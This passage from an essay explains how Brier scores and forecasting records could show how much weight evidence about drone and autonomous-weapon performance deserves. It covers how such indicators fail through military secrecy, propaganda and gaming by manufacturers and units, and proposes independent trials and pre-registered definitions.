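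In Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, 124 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 38 per cent. Founders Pledge reports that the question resolved as "no" in January 2025, which gives a Brier score of 0.38² = 0.14 (lower is better). A forecast of 10 per cent would have scored 0.01. The 38 per cent estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with that probability usually don't happen, and Founders Pledge thinks the outcome was a close call.

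Analysts need scores from many forecasts to test whether an institution discounts foreign wars too heavily. The table applies the score to the example above.

| Weight given to the war | Forecast | Score if the claim proves true | Score if it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| One half | 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Giving the evidence full weight works best if the claim proves true and dismissing it works best if the claim proves false, so a single outcome can't show how much weight the evidence deserved. An intelligence service could get a better answer by recording fifty similar claims. If about 30 per cent of them come true, it was right to ignore the evidence, but if about 56 per cent do, it should have given the evidence full weight. With far fewer claims, luck could hide the difference.

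Forecasters' scores are comparable only on shared questions because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. The article also reports that AI forecasters were approaching the Metaculus crowd by May 2026 but were still well behind the site's professionals. An AI that answers hundreds of questions a day could make such scoring much easier, provided somebody writes good questions and can find out the answers.

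### How the scheme could fail

Secrecy is the most obvious threat to these indicators, and it tends to come when they matter most, because an army that finds a guidance system that works has a strong reason to stop publishing its hit rate. Forecasters should therefore not treat a missing figure as zero. They should keep the last value, widen the range around it and ask why publication stopped. Independent data series can help. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traced Russian launches and Ukrainian shoot-downs through 2026, so readers can compare months and notice a gap or a sudden change of definition.

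Propaganda can inflate or deflate a figure, as the Israeli army's changing descriptions of its targeting software showed. Video is a particular problem with small drones because they film their own strikes. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the Drone Line* (2025) says these drones have had an "arguably outsized level of attention", but adds that their reputation has since become more deserved. The best protection is testimony against interest, such as a Ukrainian officer criticising Ukrainian software or a Russian unit adopting an expensive defence against it.

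Indicators are hard to protect from gaming because it can start after they prove useful. Once ministries use hit rates to award contracts, manufacturers will want trials on parked vehicles in open fields. If commanders reward units for filmed hits, crews will look for easy targets and good light. A count of targets struck has the same weakness, as the bombing of Gaza showed. Forecasters can also cheat by setting thresholds after seeing the data or by choosing questions with obvious answers.

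Some of these problems are preventable. An independent body could choose the trial targets at random, count every launch and publish the results after a delay long enough to protect the soldiers using the system. Forecasters could give their definitions, ratios and weights to someone outside their organisation before the figures arrive. These measures would not work for an enemy's software, where analysts will still have to rely on wreckage, intercepted messages and what prisoners are willing to explain.
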